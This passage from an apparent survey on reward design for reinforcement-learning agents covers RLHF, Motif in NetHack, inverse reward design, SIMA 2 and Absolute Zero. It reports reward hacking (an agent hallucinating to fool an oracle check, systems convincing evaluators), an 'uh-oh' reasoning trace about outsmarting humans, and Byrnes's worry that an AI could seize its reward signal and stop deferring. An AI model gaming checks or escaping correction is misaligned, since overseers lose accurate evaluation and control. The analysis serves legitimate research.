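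Agreement between a model's answers doesn't remove this difficulty. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use a language model to generate varied reward functions. They treat parts that recur often as more reliable, because consistency suggests that the model has good information about the task. This helps them avoid redundant training runs. A separate optimiser sets the numerical weights, which language models choose poorly. They then evaluate the rewards in simulation, where a common but useless part can still fail. If consistency were the only test, an omission common in human-written rewards could be mistaken for reliable knowledge.

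### Did GPT-4 remember the answers?

GPT-4 may also have drawn on reward code for similar tasks, since researchers have published such code for running robots and balancing poles for years, and language models train on public code. Ma and colleagues say GPT-4 is unlikely to have seen much about these versions of the tasks, because both benchmarks appeared around or after September 2021, when its training data ended. They acknowledge that many of the Isaac tasks were already widely used in earlier forms.

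The Eureka paper also tests for copying by measuring how closely Eureka's rewards correlated with the expert rewards during training. Most correlated only weakly, and a few of the best correlated negatively. This is good evidence that Eureka didn't copy the expert rewards wholesale, though it could still have combined familiar parts, such as a bonus for closeness or a penalty for wasted energy, in a new way.

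The correlation was higher on simpler tasks that are more common in the research literature. Ma and colleagues argue that expert rewards for hard tasks are further from the best possible, which leaves more room for different and better ones. The experiment can't distinguish this explanation from memorization, which would produce the same pattern because GPT-4's training data would have included more reward code for the common tasks.

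The training cut-off no longer does much to rule out that a model has seen the expert rewards. R2E used Qwen3-Max and ROOT used Claude 4.5 Sonnet, both released years after the benchmarks' expert rewards were published. Comparisons between methods that use the same model are still informative, since any remembered code is available to all of them. A claim that a model designs rewards better than human experts needs a harder test, with a new robot and tasks that have no public reward code.

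## Preferences from people and from a language model: the backflip and NetHack

A person may recognise a good backflip without being able to write a formula for one. But she can't score every moment of an agent's training, which may take thousands of hours. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) solved this by training a model to predict a person's choices between short video clips, then using that model as the reward function. In 2023, a system called Motif used the same method with preferences from a language model instead of a person.

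### From comparisons to a reward

Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and training adjusts its policy to earn more of the reward that the model currently predicts.
2. The program picks pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long. A person chooses the better one, calls them equally good, or says that she can't compare them.
3. The reward model adjusts to fit all the comparisons so far.

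To predict a choice between clips A and B, the program adds up the predicted rewards in each clip. With totals $R_A$ and $R_B$, the probability that the person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}}$$

Totals of 2 and 1 give a probability of 0.73, and totals of 5 and 1 give 0.98. The probability depends only on the difference, so totals of 102 and 101 also give 0.73. Chess ratings work similarly, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting who will win.

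Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the person's choice. If the model predicts 0.73 for A and the person picks A, the penalty is 0.31. If she picks B, the penalty is 1.31 and the model changes more. Christiano and colleagues also assume that 10% of answers are random, which caps the predicted probability at 95%, so one careless click on an obvious pair does less damage.

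### The backflip

The best-known result is a backflip by the hopper, the simulated one-legged robot that DIAYN also used. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, the robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat. The half-cheetah learned to move forward on one leg with 800 comparisons.

The researchers gave the feedback for these behaviours themselves and showed the results as videos, without reporting success rates. Their tests on tasks with a known reward are better evidence of reliability. On eight simulated robot tasks, training with 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. Most of this feedback came from contractors who had read only one or two sentences about the task.

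Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. In Q\*bert, the agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent did better than one trained on the game score with a standard algorithm.

A double backflip needs a reward model that takes earlier moments into account, because a single frame doesn't show how many turns the robot has completed. *Preference Transformer* (2023) uses such a model, and its hopper learned the double backflip from 300 comparisons. An agent whose reward depended only on the current step failed to learn it, which is the limit that Abel and colleagues described.

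### Over-optimising a reward model

Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the beginning of training. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. A program made these comparisons using the true game score, so none was wrong. The reward model had learned from early play and captured only part of the true reward once the agent's behaviour changed.

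Past a certain point, more predicted reward no longer means better behaviour, because training finds the cases that the reward model overrates. Researchers call this over-optimisation. Suppose a reward model for tidying is off by at most 1 point on 99 of 100 possible behaviours. The other behaviour is holding a sock in front of the camera, for which the model predicts 9 points instead of the true 0 because nobody has compared such clips. If it predicts less than 9 for everything else, a well-trained robot will block the camera. The average error is at most 1.08 points, so a test on randomly chosen behaviours would probably miss the problem.

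Fresh comparisons during training can correct this, because the judge soon sees clips of the blocked camera. Christiano and colleagues conclude that feedback should continue throughout training. But continued feedback helps only if the judge can see what is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes systems that learned to convince their evaluators, and more feedback would make that problem worse.

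The problem still affects large language models, and it is why DeepSeek used reward models only briefly when training R1. Stopping early limits the damage, but also how much the agent can learn from the reward model.

### A language model judges NetHack

*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human judge with Llama 2, a language model from Meta. It used NetHack, a game in which the player explores a randomly generated dungeon, fights monsters and collects items. On 10% to 20% of its screens, the game displays a short message such as "The door opens." or "You kill the newt!"

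The researchers gave Llama 2 about 500,000 pairs of screens, represented only by their messages. The prompt asked it to recall what it knew about NetHack, analyse both messages and choose the one that suggested more progress, or neither. It also told the model to prefer agents that raise the score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going downstairs. They then fitted a reward model $r_\phi$ with the same formula as for the backflip, and turned its output into an intrinsic reward for each message $m$:

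$$r_{\text{int}}(m) = \begin{cases} r_\phi(m)/N(m)^3 & \text{if } r_\phi(m) \ge \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $N(m)$ is the number of times the message has appeared in the current game, and $\epsilon$ is the median output of the reward model. At $N(m) = 2$, the reward is an eighth of its full value. Without this division, the agent got stuck in loops, trying to interact with armour and weapons that its available actions didn't let it use.

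Agents trained on this reward alone achieved a higher game score than agents trained on the score itself, and agents trained on both scored higher still. Agents trained only on the score hurried down the dungeon and met monsters they were too weak to fight. Motif's agents killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer.

Motif also rewards steps that only later lead to points, such as opening a door. This resembles the reward for drinking in the hungry-thirsty experiment, which was found by search, but Llama 2 could get the equivalent knowledge from text about the game. The comparison with score-trained agents slightly favors Motif because its messages came from games played by agents at various stages of training on the score.

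The reward also covered the treatment of pets, which the prompt didn't mention. Players start NetHack with a pet, and killing it earns points. Agents trained on the score killed their pet 99.4% of the time, compared with 33.4% for agents trained on Motif's reward, although the second figure varied a lot between runs. Messages about hurting a pet were among the lowest rated. But the cut-off at the median turns low ratings into zeros, so the agent didn't lose reward by hurting its pet and only had less reason to do so.

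### One sentence in the prompt

The prompt strongly affects what the agent learns. Compared with a prompt that gave no hints about good play, one that favoured gold led the agent to collect 106% more gold, one that favoured combat led to 150% more kills, and one that favoured going downstairs led to 17% more descents. Changing the prompt is much easier than writing three reward functions. The combat prompt also raised the rating of the game's message asking whether to attack the little dog, which the original prompt had discouraged.

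A user may not be able to predict the effect of a change. In one task, the agent received 50 points for finding the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. With Motif's reward added, it succeeded about 30% of the time, but it almost never left the first level. It had learned the following routine:

1. Survive for thousands of steps until a yellow mold, a type of monster, appears.
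2. Kill the mold and eat its corpse, which causes hallucinations.
3. Find another monster and avoid attacking it.
4. Stay alive until the hallucination makes that monster look like the oracle.

The program that checks for success counts a nearby character that looks like the oracle, so the agent received its 50 points.

Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition, meaning that two rewards that lead to acceptable behaviour separately lead to bad behaviour together. The evidence that both rewards are acceptable separately is thin, because agents trained only on the oracle reward made no meaningful progress on the task and so had no chance to show whether they would exploit the faulty check. A simpler explanation is that the check was always faulty and Motif gave the agent enough skill to exploit it. Either way, testing each reward separately would not have revealed the problem.

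A reworded prompt with nearly the same meaning led the agent to go down the dungeon and look for the real oracle. The researchers removed the exploit directly by changing the human-written success check, rather than the language model's preferences, to require that the agent not be hallucinating. Motif still solved the task with the original prompt, though less often.

### ONI and MaestroMotif

Motif needs a varied collection of messages before training starts, and an agent usually needs a workable reward to collect them. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) removes this requirement with a system called ONI. While the agent plays, a smaller Llama model labels the messages the agent encounters as helpful or unhelpful, and a reward model learns from these labels. Learning during play also keeps the reward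 model up to date with the agent's behaviour, which is how the endless Pong rallies were fixed.

ONI labelled about 810,000 messages during 2 billion steps of play, roughly one for every 2,500 steps. Its main version matched Motif on every task except finding the oracle. Without any reward from the game, it beat Motif on three of four measures of progress. Keeping only 1% of the labels made little difference to this version's performance. The language model could therefore provide a usable reward with far fewer labels, at least early in the game, where many messages repeat.

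Long tasks are still hard to learn from a single reward. *MaestroMotif* (Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) divides the work into five skills: exploring, going down, going up, trading with shopkeepers and using altars. People describe each skill, and a language model's preferences supply a separate reward for it. Another language model writes code that controls when each skill starts and stops. Once the skills are trained, a user can describe a new task in words, and that model writes a program that combines them, with no further training needed.

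The table shows how often the agents reached three places in the dungeon. The last two methods trained separately for each task.

| Destination | MaestroMotif | Motif | Task reward plus game score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gnomish Mines | 46% | 9% | 3.2% |
| Delphi, the oracle's level | 29% | 2% | 0% |
| Minetown | 7.2% | 0% | 0% |

MaestroMotif also solved 7% to 25% of attempts at three longer tasks, such as finding the Mines, eating there when hungry and then reaching the Delphi, while the other language-based methods solved none. MaestroMotif's success depends on the people who chose the five skills, because the program can only combine what the agent has learned. Most skills failed to improve when the researchers trained them in separate games instead of together. An agent can't practise trading, for example, until it can explore well enough to find a shop.

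### What changes with the judge

The most obvious difference is the time and money needed to collect the comparisons. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for an Atari game cost about $25. People typically needed three to five seconds per comparison. At that speed, they would need roughly 420 to 690 hours to make Motif's 500,000 comparisons, and they would have to repeat the work for each new prompt.

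A language model can also judge many activities, but only if it knows enough about them and receives a usable description. FLAN-T5 XXL, an older model, called NetHack a first-person shooter when the Motif team asked about the game. Llama 2 knew the game well, and larger versions produced better rewards than smaller ones. Messages may become less necessary as models learn to interpret pictures. Schoepp and colleagues list RL-VLM-F (2024), which obtains rewards from models that accept images.

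People's errors also differ from a language model's. If many people make unrelated mistakes, more comparisons average them out. Llama 2 tended to prefer longer messages, and training on half a million of its comparisons only makes the reward model reproduce that preference more precisely. Researchers can spread such errors by copying each other's prompts. *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (2024) uses almost the same NetHack prompt as Motif, including the advice about monsters, gold and stairs. People can share a bias too, especially when they all follow the same instructions, but a developer can at least recruit people with different backgrounds.

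The hardest case is behaviour that nobody has described. A person watching the hopper can judge a movement she has never seen or read about. Motif's language model reads only the game's messages, and most screens have none, so it can't rate an event that the messages leave out. A second language model trained on similar text might not detect the omission either, which is the kind of circularity that limited LEARN-Opt.

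The judgement behind Motif's reward comes partly from the person who wrote the prompt and partly from the many people whose writing Llama 2 was trained on. Developers had also tuned Llama 2 on human preferences, so people's comparisons influenced the model before Motif used it on NetHack. None of these people decided how to rate a particular message, and no one could easily ask them whether the result was what they meant.

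### A stated reward as evidence

All of these methods produce a reward function that the agent maximises as given. An alternative is to treat what people say or do as evidence about a reward that the agent doesn't know. In inverse reinforcement learning, for example, the agent watches demonstrations and infers which reward would explain them. This is useful when a person can demonstrate the task, but nobody can demonstrate a backflip in a one-legged robot's body.

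*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies the same idea to a reward function that somebody has written. In its example, an engineer named Alice designs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks about lava, because there is none where she tests the robot. If the robot later encounters lava and follows her reward literally, it may drive into it.

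Their main assumption is that Alice probably chose a reward that leads to good behaviour in the training environment. With $\tilde{r}$ for the reward she wrote and $r^*$ for what she wants,

$$P(\tilde{r} \mid r^*) \propto \exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[r^*(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi_{\tilde{r}}\right]\right)$$

Here $\xi$ is a path through the training environment, $\pi_{\tilde{r}}$ is the policy that the written reward produces there, and $\beta$ measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. The robot combines this with its initial beliefs to estimate $r^*$.

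Suppose the robot initially believes that a lava square is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10 points to Alice. No training path includes lava, so all three values explain her choice equally well and remain equally likely. The robot must then choose between crossing one lava square and taking a detour that loses 4 points. The lava is worth 0 on average, so a robot that maximises the average would drive through it. A robot that plans for the worst case compares a loss of 10 with a loss of 4 and takes the detour. Uncertainty about the reward is therefore not enough to keep the robot off the lava, which is why Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combine it with planning that avoids risk.

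In their simulated tests, a robot that followed the written reward went through the lava, while one that used their method went around it. The method also helped when two sensors that had always agreed in training began to disagree. The robot chose a target that registered as valuable on both sensors instead of one that did so only on the sensor used in Alice's reward.

Here the designer is limited rather than the agent, the reverse of the situation that Singh, Lewis and Barto studied. But a cautious robot would avoid a harmless new carpet for the same reason it avoids lava, unless it could ask about the carpet. People also have to supply the possible rewards and the initial beliefs. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the possible true rewards can differ from those a designer can write. The robot still can't infer a preference that is missing from the possible true rewards.

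### Assistance games and Byrnes's doubts

An assistance game extends this idea from one written reward to a continuing interaction. A person and a robot share a reward function, but only the person knows what it is. If she starts putting cups in the dishwasher, the robot can infer that she wants the kitchen clean and bring her the plates. It may also ask a question when the answer is worth the interruption. Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a special case in which the person can act only by stating preferences.

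The assistant has to consider many possible goals, which makes these games hard to solve. *AssistanceZero* (2025) aims to make this practical in an environment with about $10^{400}$ possible goals, too many to check one by one. It builds on methods for solving large games and for modelling human behaviour. This set of goals comes closer to the range of things people ask of an assistant, but, as with XLand's $10^{18}$ goals, it may still not include what a particular person wants. The result also depends on the model of human behaviour. If the owner puts a cup in the dishwasher by mistake, an assistant that treats every action as deliberate will learn the wrong goal.

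Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that resembles the brain, counts these approaches among the many ideas that reward design needs. But he doubts, without being certain, that they are a step forward on the problems that worry him most:

- An AI that learns its own model of the world has no label on the part that represents a person or her values, so it is unclear what "her reward" refers to.
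- The AI might take control of the signal it learns from instead of doing what the signal was meant to encourage.
- Once it has learned all it can from the person, uncertainty no longer gives it a reason to defer to her, even if it has reached the wrong conclusion.
- The methods may not work with the brain-like AI he studies, or may produce much weaker systems.
- Learning what one person wants at the moment, and then wanting it too, may not do much to make a superintelligent AI safe.

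The best reply begins with the second point. In an assistance game, the reward is what the person wants, and her feedback is only evidence about it, so forcing her to press an approval button would bring the assistant no reward. An agent that maximises the output of a reward model lacks this protection. But the reply assumes that the assistant correctly understands what its evidence indicates. That assumption is the subject of Byrnes's first point, and the theory doesn't explain how to ensure that it holds in a trained neural network.

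A defender can also accept a smaller claim. To stop at the lava, Alice's robot only needs to recognise that her reward was never tested there, which doesn't take a complete theory of human values. Recognising such gaps would prevent some of the mistakes in this report's earlier cases, whoever or whatever wrote the reward, even if Byrnes is right that it leaves the problem of superintelligent AI largely unsolved.

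## Tasks the system sets itself: SIMA 2 and Absolute Zero

Language models wrote Eureka's rewards and supplied Motif's preferences, but people chose the tasks. If a model can also invent the tasks, an agent could practise far more skills than any team could list. The system still needs a way to determine whether each attempt succeeded. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 uses a language model to assess the attempt from a video, while Absolute Zero, from Tsinghua University and two other institutions, uses a Python interpreter to check it by running code.

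### Suggested goals and invented worlds

*Human-Centric Reward Design* (Du, 2023) tests an early system of this kind, ELLM, in a small survival game called Crafter. OpenAI's GPT-3 receives a description of the agent's situation and suggests goals, such as chopping down a tree. A captioning program then describes what the agent did, and a network called SentenceBERT measures how similar the caption is in meaning to the suggested goal. The reward depends on this similarity, and a filter stops the agent from earning it repeatedly for the same goal.

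Similar wording can make the reward inaccurate. An agent that chopped a tree was also very likely to receive the reward for chopping grass, presumably because the two phrases are alike.

OMNI (2023), whose authors include Lehman and Stanley of novelty search, uses a language model to judge which tasks are interesting. Its successor OMNI-EPIC (2025) also has the model write code for new environments and for the tests of success. A language model has learned what people find worth doing from a lot of text, so it can reject the trivial novelty that misled novelty search in the maze without outer walls. But when a model writes both the task and its test, the same misunderstanding can affect both, as in LEARN-Opt.

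### Gemini sets the task and scores the attempt

*SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent that plays 3D video games from the picture on the screen, using a keyboard and mouse as a person would. The agent is a small version of Google's Gemini model with further training on gameplay. To improve in a new game, it goes through the following loop:

1. A second Gemini model, the task setter, gives the agent an instruction that it can probably carry out from its current situation.
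2. The agent tries to carry it out.
3. A third Gemini model watches a video of the attempt and scores it from 0 to 100. Its rubric covers whether the agent completed the task and whether it avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as a success.
4. The agent trains on its scored attempts, and the task setter can use the scores to concentrate on weak skills.

The team tested the loop in ASKA, a Viking survival game that the agent had never trained on. They first replaced the task setter with a fixed list of tasks, such as gathering berries, extinguishing a campfire and opening a workshop's menu. At the start, the agent succeeded on less than a quarter of them. After several rounds, it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played the game for several hours.

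The second test used the whole loop. The team prompted the task setter to focus on skills that help a player advance, such as gathering, crafting and building. ASKA's crafting menu differs a lot from those in the training games, and the agent struggled with it until it practised on tasks from the task setter. People then gave the improved agent instructions for working through the game's sequence of inventions. It got much further than the original agent and built a shelter within an hour.

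The third test took place in Genie 3, a DeepMind model that generates interactive worlds from a description. The agent practised in city scenes, on tasks such as looking for a lollipop in a sweet shop. Its scores rose on nearly all of these tasks, often by 25 points or more. It had not practised in natural landscapes, but its scores also rose on most tasks there, such as walking to a red mushroom.

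### Who checks Gemini's scores?

The same reward model that had trained the agent also gave most of these scores, including the human players' scores in ASKA. The agent "beat" the players in the sense that Gemini rated its videos higher. The rubric penalises unnecessary actions, so a player who looked around on the way to the berries may have lost points. Scores would also rise if the agent had learned to exploit a fault in the reward model.

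The team did use human judgement when writing the rubric, adjusting the prompt until its scores matched people's choices between pairs of videos in a small dataset. The paper doesn't report how often the scores and choices agreed, or whether anyone repeated the comparison with videos of the improved agent. Repeating it would matter more, because the agent's behaviour had changed by then, as it had before the endless Pong rallies.

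Perfect agreement is unrealistic because people disagree with one another. In a simulated household that Du used to test success detectors, this disagreement limited human accuracy to about 88%. The SIMA team collects five human ratings per video when it evaluates its agents on tasks that a program can't check.

The shelter is better evidence because ASKA's own rules determine whether a player has built one. The team also had automatic tests for ASKA that read text on the screen, and their results would have been a useful check on the fixed tasks. Genie 3 has no such game rules, so the video score is the only measure of success there.

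A household robot would usually be in the same position as the agent in Genie 3. If it puts away a plate that is greasy on the back, a model that sees only the front will give it the highest score. That score would not lead the task setter to assign more practice at washing plates.

Before Gemini began to invent tasks, the agent had also learned from people how to move and what a reasonable task looks like. Without training on gameplay, Gemini models succeeded on only 3.2% to 7.0% of the tasks in the training games, so the team trained the agent on a large collection of human play. In some sessions, one person gave instructions while another carried them out. Contractors also suggested most of the tasks for an earlier stage of reinforcement learning, and the team removed those that people couldn't finish in time.

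### One model that writes and solves puzzles

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu et al., 2025) replaces the video judge with a program that rejects wrong answers, however persuasive they are. A single language model alternates between two roles, writing puzzles about short Python programs as the proposer and trying to solve them as the solver. Training in both roles updates the same network.

Every puzzle is built from a program, an input and the output that the program returns for it. Take a program that squares a whole number and keeps the last digit, so that 7 gives 9. (This example is invented.) Hiding a different part produces a different kind of puzzle:

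- Deduction: the solver sees the program and the input 7, and has to predict the output, 9.
- Abduction: the solver sees the program and the output 9, and has to find an input. The answers 3, 7 and 13 are all correct, because Python only checks that the program returns 9.
- Induction: the solver sees some pairs of inputs and outputs, along with a short message about the program, and has to write a program that fits. Python tests it on further pairs that the solver has not seen.

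Before a puzzle is used for training, Python runs the proposed program. The program must finish without an error, avoid a list of forbidden packages and return the same output on two runs. The last condition excludes most programs that use randomness, although one that returns a coin toss would pass half the time. The proposer's prompt also includes several of its earlier puzzles and an instruction to write something different.

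### The proposer's reward

The solver earns 1 point for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds. If $\bar{r}$ is the share of successful attempts, then

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar{r} = 0 \text{ or } \bar{r} = 1 \\ 1 - \bar{r} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With eight attempts per puzzle, this gives:

| Successes | Solve rate | Proposer's reward |
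|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 |

Separately, the system subtracts half a point for a well-formatted response that is wrong and a whole point for a formatting error.

Zhao and colleagues write that puzzles of moderate difficulty earn the most. In the table, the highest reward goes to a puzzle that the solver gets right only once, which hardly seems moderate. The explanation is that the proposer can't aim for exactly one success. If the solver has a chance $p$ of solving a puzzle on each independent attempt, the proposer's average reward over eight attempts is

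$$1 - p - (1 - p)^8$$

The average reward is highest, at about 0.65, when the solver's chance of success on each attempt, $p$, is roughly 0.26. For a puzzle with a 5% chance, the average is only 0.29, because all eight attempts usually fail. The best difficulty depends on the number of attempts, and with 100 attempts it would be a puzzle that the solver gets right about 4.5% of the time.

The proposer's reward measures difficulty, not learning progress. Suppose the proposer writes a program that scrambles its input thoroughly and returns one of four numbers. The program is deterministic, so it passes Python's checks, but a solver that can't follow the scrambling will guess correctly a quarter of the time. The proposer would keep earning close to the maximum reward for this puzzle indefinitely, even though the solver learned nothing from it. This is a version of the noisy TV problem, which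 a reward for learning progress would avoid.

### Results without a question set

Zhao and colleagues trained several open models and tested them on three coding and six mathematics benchmarks. The table compares their best 7-billion-parameter model with models of the same size trained on questions from existing collections.

| Model | Training questions from outside | Coding | Mathematics | Average |
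|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, before training | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| The same model after Absolute Zero | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| CodeR1-12k | 12,000 | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| PRIME-Zero | 484,000 | 37.2 | 45.8 | 41.5 |

The gain in mathematics is the most surprising result, because the model had practised only on programs. Models trained on human-selected coding problems improved by an average of just 0.65 points in mathematics. But the claim to the best overall result is based on the average of the two subjects. Several models that trained on mathematics did better in mathematics, and this model's lead in coding is 0.3 points. The models also had different starting points, since CodeR1 began with a version of Qwen that could already follow instructions. Some tests are small, and the rise from 6.7% to 20% on the 2024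 AIME is a rise from two correct answers to six.

Larger models gained more, with overall improvements of 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 for 7 billion and 13.2 for 14 billion. On tests similar to the training puzzles, the smallest model levelled off while the two larger ones were still improving after 200 training steps. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gained 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 points from a method that used human-selected questions.

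Training the proposer accounted for only a small part of the gain. Starting from the ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the full method raised the average from 39.8 to 46.8. Prompting the model for puzzles and training it only to solve them raised the average to 45.4, about 80% of the gain. Removing two of the three kinds of puzzle hurt more, lowering the full method's result to 43.3. On this evidence, the kinds of puzzle that people chose contributed more than the reward for inventing good ones.

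### The "uh-oh moment"

During training, the Llama model sometimes produced reasoning that worried the researchers. In the published example, it plans a "ludicrous and convoluted" function whose stated aim is to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this the "uh-oh moment" and conclude that such systems still need oversight.

The passage is weak evidence that the model had acquired a hostile goal. The model's instructions were to write a puzzle that a "test subject" would find difficult, and they described the puzzle as an IQ test. The model may have just restated this in a grandiose way. But the reward would not have discouraged a worse passage, because Python checks only the program and the answer, and the rest of the text doesn't affect the score as long as it follows the required format. To catch such a passage, someone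 would have to read the text or write another program to monitor it.

### What "zero data" leaves out

The name refers to the absence of outside questions and answers during this stage of training. People still supplied the following:

- The text and code from which the starting model had learned to write programs at all.
- The three kinds of puzzle and the formula for the proposer's reward.
- The rules of Python, which determine every correct answer.
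- The list of forbidden packages and the requirement that programs be deterministic.
- Prompts that ask for creative programs requiring many steps of reasoning, and suggest ingredients such as trees, graphs and recursion.
- One example to start from, a program that returns its input unchanged. The researchers say that the model could have started without it.

People also wrote the benchmarks that showed whether this practice was useful. Python can check the answer to a task, such as finding the third element of a scrambled list, but not whether the task is worth solving. In SIMA 2, Gemini draws on human text to choose tasks that look useful, then judges the agent's attempts imperfectly. In Absolute Zero, the checking is nearly perfect but covers only what a short program can express.

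### Does the practice stay varied?

An agent that sets its own tasks could keep improving or end up repeating itself. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) tracked the entropy of models during Absolute Zero training. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads probability across possible continuations. If four continuations are equally likely, the entropy is 1.39, and if one has a 97% chance and the others 1% each, it is about 0.17. The proposed questions became harder as training went on, but the entropy fell, as it does in other training with verifiable rewards. A model with low entropy rarely tries anything new, so it has fewer chances to discover a better method.

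Entropy stayed higher when the researchers stopped training the proposer. They suggest that entropy falls faster under the usual method because training either role updates the same network. Zhao and colleagues found that leaving the proposer untrained lowered performance by only 1.4 points. A frozen proposer therefore seems like a reasonable choice for longer runs, though neither experiment tested how far such a run could go.

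Zhao and colleagues had measured rising diversity in their proposed programs and answers. That isn't necessarily a contradiction, because questions can be worded differently but have repetitive content. "Anna has 3 apples and buys 4" and "Ben has 12 pens and finds 9" differ in nearly every word, but both require adding two numbers. *R-Diverse* (2026) calls this "Diversity Illusion" and identifies it as a key cause of collapse in self-play. Its remedy combines a penalty based on a memory of earlier questions with a measure that compares the skills questions require. The paper reports sustained improvement, but its skill measure relies on code and may not suit subjects that are hard to formalise. As with VendiRL, somebody has to choose the measure of similarity.

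Another remedy is to bring in outside material. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) describes SPICE, in which a model retrieves passages from a collection of documents and writes questions about them. The documents provide subjects the model might never have chosen, but they also make the system depend on human text again.

### Rewards for agreement and confidence

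The interpreter works only for code, so some methods reward a model for giving consistent answers. Zhao and colleagues mention three from 2025, TTRL, EMPO and Genius, which train on human-written questions without reference answers. TTRL has the model answer a question many times and treats the most common answer as correct.

Suppose a question has two plausible answers and the model answers it 15 times. If each attempt has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 79% of the time, so training on the majority's answer will usually help. If each attempt has a 40% chance, the majority is right only 21% of the time, and training will usually make the wrong answer more likely. Once all 15 answers agree, that question provides no further training signal under a formula like DeepSeek's. As with LEARN-Opt's analysers, voting can't correct a mistake that most of the answers share.

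The danger is greater when the model also writes the questions. An interpreter does two jobs in such a system. It acts as a gate that keeps invalid puzzles out of the training data, and it can supply the true result for the rewards. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) separates these jobs by comparing seven combinations of gate and rewards on a Python task. It then repeats the comparison in a tiny artificial language, where every program returns a single whole number, to rule out quirks of Python as the cause of the results.

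Without the gate, training collapsed irreversibly under every reward tested. When the solver's reward was intrinsic, meaning it didn't use the true result, giving the proposer access to the truth made the collapse faster. The paper calls this the "Grounded Proposer Paradox". The collapse may be faster because such a proposer learns to find puzzles the solver often gets wrong. A solver rewarded for its own consistency would then practise its mistakes on those puzzles.

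This is good evidence that accurate rewards can't make up for bad training data, at least in these two settings. It also means that developers can't judge the parts of such a loop one at a time. Here, even a more accurate proposer did harm when paired with a solver that had no access to the truth. Motif's agent, with its hallucinated oracle, failed through a similar combination.

A model's confidence can be more useful if it concerns somebody else's answer. In *OPERA*, Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026) train models for creative writing, where no program can check the result. They measure the probability the model assigns to a reference text before and after it reasons about the request. They reward reasoning steps that contain a phrase of reconsideration, such as "wait", and raise this probability. A second reward compares complete responses by the same measure. The model can't raise this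 reward merely by agreeing with itself, because the reference text is fixed.

With this method, the average score of Llama 3.1 8B on the paper's benchmarks rose from 18.47 to 40.97. The rewards don't account for all of this gain, because the model first trained on up to 20,000 reasoning examples that a larger model had generated. Jiang and colleagues criticise language-model judges as biased and unstable but use them to score the writing at the end, which they acknowledge may introduce bias. Whoever wrote the reference texts sets the standard of success, so a response that is good in an entirely different way may receive little reward.

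### Tasks that no program can check

Without a verifier, a system also cannot measure how difficult its tasks are. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) points out that the success rate can set the difficulty of the next task only where success can be observed. In open-ended subjects, a proposer may therefore swing between trivial tasks and ones so hard that the solver learns nothing. It also tends to choose tidy, familiar tasks over rarer and more demanding ones, such as those that involve a subtle metaphor. A proposer that was not trained for the role would have the same preference, because it comes from the text the model learned from.

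Robots face both difficulties, and their mistakes can break things. In *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026) survey robots that keep learning after purchase, including some that create their own tasks. They find that world models, which predict the results of actions, are gradually replacing people in checking changes to these robots. They propose that every update should pass such a check before the robot adopts it, with people overseeing the process. The check would work like the gate in *Survive or Collapse*, but with a learned model in place of the interpreter. If the model wrongly predicts that a stack of plates will stay upright, an update may pass the check and the robot may still drop the plates.

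## Rewards from the world or from built-in drives: Silver and Sutton, and Byrnes

A robot can also find out whether a stack of plates stays upright by stacking them. David Silver, who played a central role in building AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton want agents to get their rewards from outcomes like this, which nobody has to judge in advance. Steven Byrnes expects such agents to become very capable and very dangerous. He looks for a better reward function in the human brain, whose built-in drives include compassion as well as hunger.

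### One reward in a rich world

*Reward is enough*, which Silver and Sutton wrote with Satinder Singh and Doina Precup in 2021, proposes that maximising a single reward could produce most or all of the abilities that make up intelligence. The argument has four steps:

1. An agent that maximises a reward does whatever raises that reward in its environment.
2. In a complex environment, this takes many abilities. To stay fed, a squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to hide them, remember the places and mislead rivals about them.
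3. The agent will therefore have all these abilities, although nobody rewarded them separately.
4. Many other rewards demand similar abilities, so general intelligence may depend little on which reward the agent has.

The paper illustrates the last step with an agent that gets +1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to learn how tides move pebbles, persuade people to help, and eventually build a corporation.

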